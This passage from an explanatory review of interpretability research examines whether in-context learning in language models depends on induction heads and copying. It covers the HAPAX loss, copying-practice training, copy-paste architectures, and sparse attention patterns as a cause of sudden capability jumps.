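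The higher scores in the second and fourth rows are less impressive than they look, because the HAPAX loss actively discourages copying as well as withholding a reward for it. When a token has occurred before, the loss counts only the cases where something new follows it, so copying the earlier continuation is always wrong. Six of the ten heads that attended most like induction heads in the HAPAX model made the repeated token less likely. Avoiding words from the prompt helps when the right answer is never among the demonstrations, and hurts when it is. On sentiment classification, the smaller HAPAX model scored 36.8% against the ordinary model's 2.7% when the demonstrations excluded the right label, but only 17.4% against 64.6% when the demonstrations were unrestricted.

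Tasks with many possible answers provide a fairer comparison. On antonyms, synonyms, plurals and past tenses, the HAPAX model averaged 39.8% and the ordinary model 30.3%. On translation into English, they scored 6.1% and 4.3%. These scores are low, but they don't suggest that the model needed to be good at copying first.

The HAPAX model could still copy somewhat, so Şahin and colleagues trained a stricter version that also ignored pairs of similar tokens. This removed 52.5% of positions from the loss. The stricter model lost nearly all its ability to copy random sequences but still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model. Its average score on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, though it's hard to tell how much of that drop comes from less copying and how much from losing over half the training signal.

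Function vector heads and concept induction heads also formed under HAPAX, so neither kind probably needs a stage of strong literal copying. They may still need components that copying also uses, such as previous-token heads. Those can develop for other reasons, since they also help combine the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split.

Changing the loss worked better than changing the heads. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the usual attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset strong induction heads to random weights in a smaller model, that model developed about three times as many as usual. A model will evidently learn to copy if copying improves its predictions enough on the training data, so suppressing one circuit during training doesn't ensure that the model can't copy.

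### More practice at copying

Sabry and Belz did the opposite and trained models on extra copying examples. They mixed sequences into the natural training text, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, half of the natural texts came with such a sequence, and this share fell steadily to zero. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with and without these sequences, using the same total computation, so the sequences replaced some of the natural text.

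The copying practice made induction heads appear in earlier layers of the two smaller models, but it didn't reliably improve few-shot accuracy. Models of the same size did about equally well on standard benchmarks. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the one-billion-parameter model did best when trained on natural text alone. Models with copying practice were also worse at predicting new text. At one billion parameters, their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 14.9, compared with 14.1 without the practice.

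Sabry and Belz then disabled the strongest induction heads in each layer to see how much the simple tasks depended on them. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy, with the effect of disabling random heads in brackets.

| Model size | Natural text only | With copying practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −4.9% (+7.3%) |
| 0.5B | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) |
| 1B | −19.5% (−4.0%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |

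They conclude that a head can have the signature of induction without the model relying on it, and that natural text produces induction heads that matter more. The results for the smallest model fit this conclusion well, but those for the other two support it less. After subtracting the effect of random heads, the 0.5-billion-parameter model depended more on its induction heads after copying practice (14.1 points against 10.4). At one billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had both the stronger induction signature and the larger drop, so signature and reliance went together.

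In another version, the second half of each sequence repeated the tokens in reverse order. To copy backwards, a head must find the earlier occurrence of a token and retrieve the token before it. The models developed almost no heads of this kind. Frequent examples of a pattern therefore do not always produce the attention head that would seem to suit it.

### A separate part for copying

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built copying into the architecture. About 60% of the tokens in their training text had already appeared within the preceding context of up to 4,000 tokens. Their models have the usual output layer, which gives a probability p_LM to every token in the vocabulary, and an additional component that points to earlier positions in the prompt. The probability that this component gives to a token v is the total attention on positions where v occurs:

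p_copy(v) = Σ_{j: x_j = v} a_j

The model then mixes the two predictions, with a weight λ that it learns to adjust at each step:

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_LM(v) + λ p_copy(v)

Like a vote among labels, the copying component can't favour a word that isn't in the prompt.

Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. With full attention, their largest copy-paste model reached an ordinary model's final loss in about four fifths of the training. It scored 28.3 on the few-shot part of LongBench, a test of long texts, compared with 20.7 for the ordinary model. The copy-paste models also relied on fewer induction heads, which Godey and Artzi interpret as a sign that the new component had taken over part of the heads' role.

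The copy-paste models had better few-shot scores with fewer induction heads, which suggests that a model doesn't need induction heads for everything they usually do. But these models can still copy, so the result isn't evidence that in-context learning works without copying. The better scores may also reflect better training in general. Godey and Artzi attribute much of the improvement to the more detailed training signal that the copying component gives the rest of the network, and the models also got better at predicting tokens they didn't copy. The copying component works only at the output, so later layers can't use what it retrieves. The remaining induction heads may do copying that other parts of the model need for further computation.

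### Why abilities can appear together

The HAPAX results weaken the argument from timing, but they don't explain why copying and other abilities so often appear suddenly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that each of these abilities depends on heads that attend to a few specific positions, and that such patterns are hard to learn. They examined Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs per size, each with different random starting weights.

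In one test, the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, but larger models learned it earlier on average. In each run, the probability of the correct digit rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next.

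Baherwani and colleagues then took attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the rise and inserted them into the one just before it. Patterns from 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could evidently already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. This is good evidence that the model had lacked the right attention patterns, but the test was fairly easy to pass. They chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, and in a copying task, a pattern that points to the right digit nearly determines the answer.

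An artificial task shows that timing can be misleading. The model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each determined by whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of 1s. The choice of input bits stayed fixed throughout training, and the model didn't need any output bit to work out another. A one-layer model learned the outputs in a series of jumps, and each time, heads suddenly focused on the relevant bits. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the heads towards the right positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

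Without that bias, the order of the jumps changed with the random starting weights. In a single run, the model learned one output bit before another, or two close together, although neither depended on the other. The same could happen with copying and translation in a language model. A consistent order across many runs would be better evidence that one ability depends on the other, but the earlier one might only be easier to learn. A stronger test is to prevent the earlier ability and see whether the later one still appears. In the HAPAX experiments, most of the abstractive abilities still appeared.
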